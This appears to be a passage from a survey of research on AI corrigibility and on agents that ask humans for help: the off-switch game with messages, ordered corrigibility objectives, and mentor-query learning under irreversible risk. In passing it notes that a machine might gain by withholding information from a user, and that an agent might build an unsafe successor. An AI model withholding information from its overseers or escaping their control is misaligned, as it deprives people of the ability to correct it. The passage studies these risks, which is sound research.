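The paper also covers a user who ignores what the machine's decision to ask reveals about the code. The surprising effects remain with such a user, and giving the user more information can even lower the expected value, so a machine could gain by withholding it.

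### Which messages help

If the machine can report everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always waits for the user to decide. In the file deletion example, the machine only needs to report "legacy" or "modern". The user can then run the code in exactly the two cases where it is compatible, for an expected value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The expected value is the same if the user reports the version number instead, but then the machine has all the information and can decide without waiting.

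The effects of partial reports are less predictable. Garber and colleagues show that for any limited number of messages, there is a game where allowing the machine one more message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Limiting what the human can say can also make the machine wait less. A designer therefore cannot assume that a slightly more informative prompt will leave more decisions with the operator.

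Even the result for full reports is fragile. Always waiting is only tied for best, so even a small penalty for interrupting the human could make another plan better. The result also assumes that the human can take in the whole report. Most coding agents show one-line commands, which fall far short of full disclosure, but a complete record of what the agent has seen would be far too long to read.

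*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function can make a machine meet all five standard requirements for corrigibility in every problem where it can be switched off, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe. The paper therefore gives the machine five separate objectives in strict order: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its side effects on the world, and doing its task. Because the order is strict, no amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer.

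Nayebi proves that such a machine is corrigible in Garber and colleagues' game. The users' prohibitions in the Electric Elves worked the same way, since no benefit could override them. But in the file deletion example without messages, a machine that always waits gets 1 instead of 1.75.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

In the off-switch game, the machine already has some idea of what its action is worth. A machine that is still learning may have none, and most learning algorithms find out by trying everything, which is unsafe if some mistakes are permanent. If one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee a good result without outside help.

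In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can, at each step, ask a mentor to show what they would do. They measure the agent by its regret, which is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the total the agent earns. They prove that both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks can fall towards zero as the agent runs for longer.

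At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent goes ahead. If not, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also asks occasionally at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving. Apart from these random queries, the agent decides whether to ask by how unfamiliar the situation is, whereas KnowNo applied a calibrated cut-off to the model's score for each option.

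The proof assumes that if an action was right in one situation, the extra risk of using it in another is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The paper calls this local generalisation. For instance, a doctor's advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should mostly hold for a 3.1-millimetre spot.

The number of questions over T steps grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

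where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If constant factors are ignored, an agent in a one-dimensional world asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3 per cent. With ten dimensions, it asks about 530,000, more than half. To bring that down to 1 per cent, it would have to run for about 10⁴⁴ steps. A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, so the theorem shows that safe learning of this kind is possible in principle but does not provide a usable method. Plaut and colleagues say as much, and suggest that starting the agent with a set of past examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

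The other assumptions are also demanding. The agent must observe the situation completely and measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognising when something is new, and nobody knows how to build a detector that does this. The agent must also know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's. The mentor must answer every question before the agent acts, which rules out emergencies like those that TCAS handles.

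The mentor may be imperfect, but the agent is then guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. The agent never checks the mentor's answers. A car built this way that asked about the school bus in Austin would have copied the human remote agent's mistake, and might have repeated it in similar situations without asking.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves related results for an agent that considers every explanation of its experience that a computer program could express. When its uncertainty about which is right makes its own plan risky, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. Its regret compared with the best of its mentors grows more slowly than the number of steps. Its own plan will not cause any given event that has a simple enough description until a mentor has caused it first, which protects against simple kinds of disaster only while the mentors avoid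 them. No computer can run this idealized agent, and the paper leaves to future work both practical approximations and how to stop the agent from building an unsafe successor.

If no mentor is available, the agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that chooses at each step between acting and abstaining, when a wrong action can do unlimited damage. An algorithm that always starts by trying things out can have infinite expected regret. A cautious one can do well if the situations it meets are drawn independently from the same distribution, although its guarantee also weakens rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. If every situation is far from anything the agent already knows, no algorithm can succeed, because the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking.
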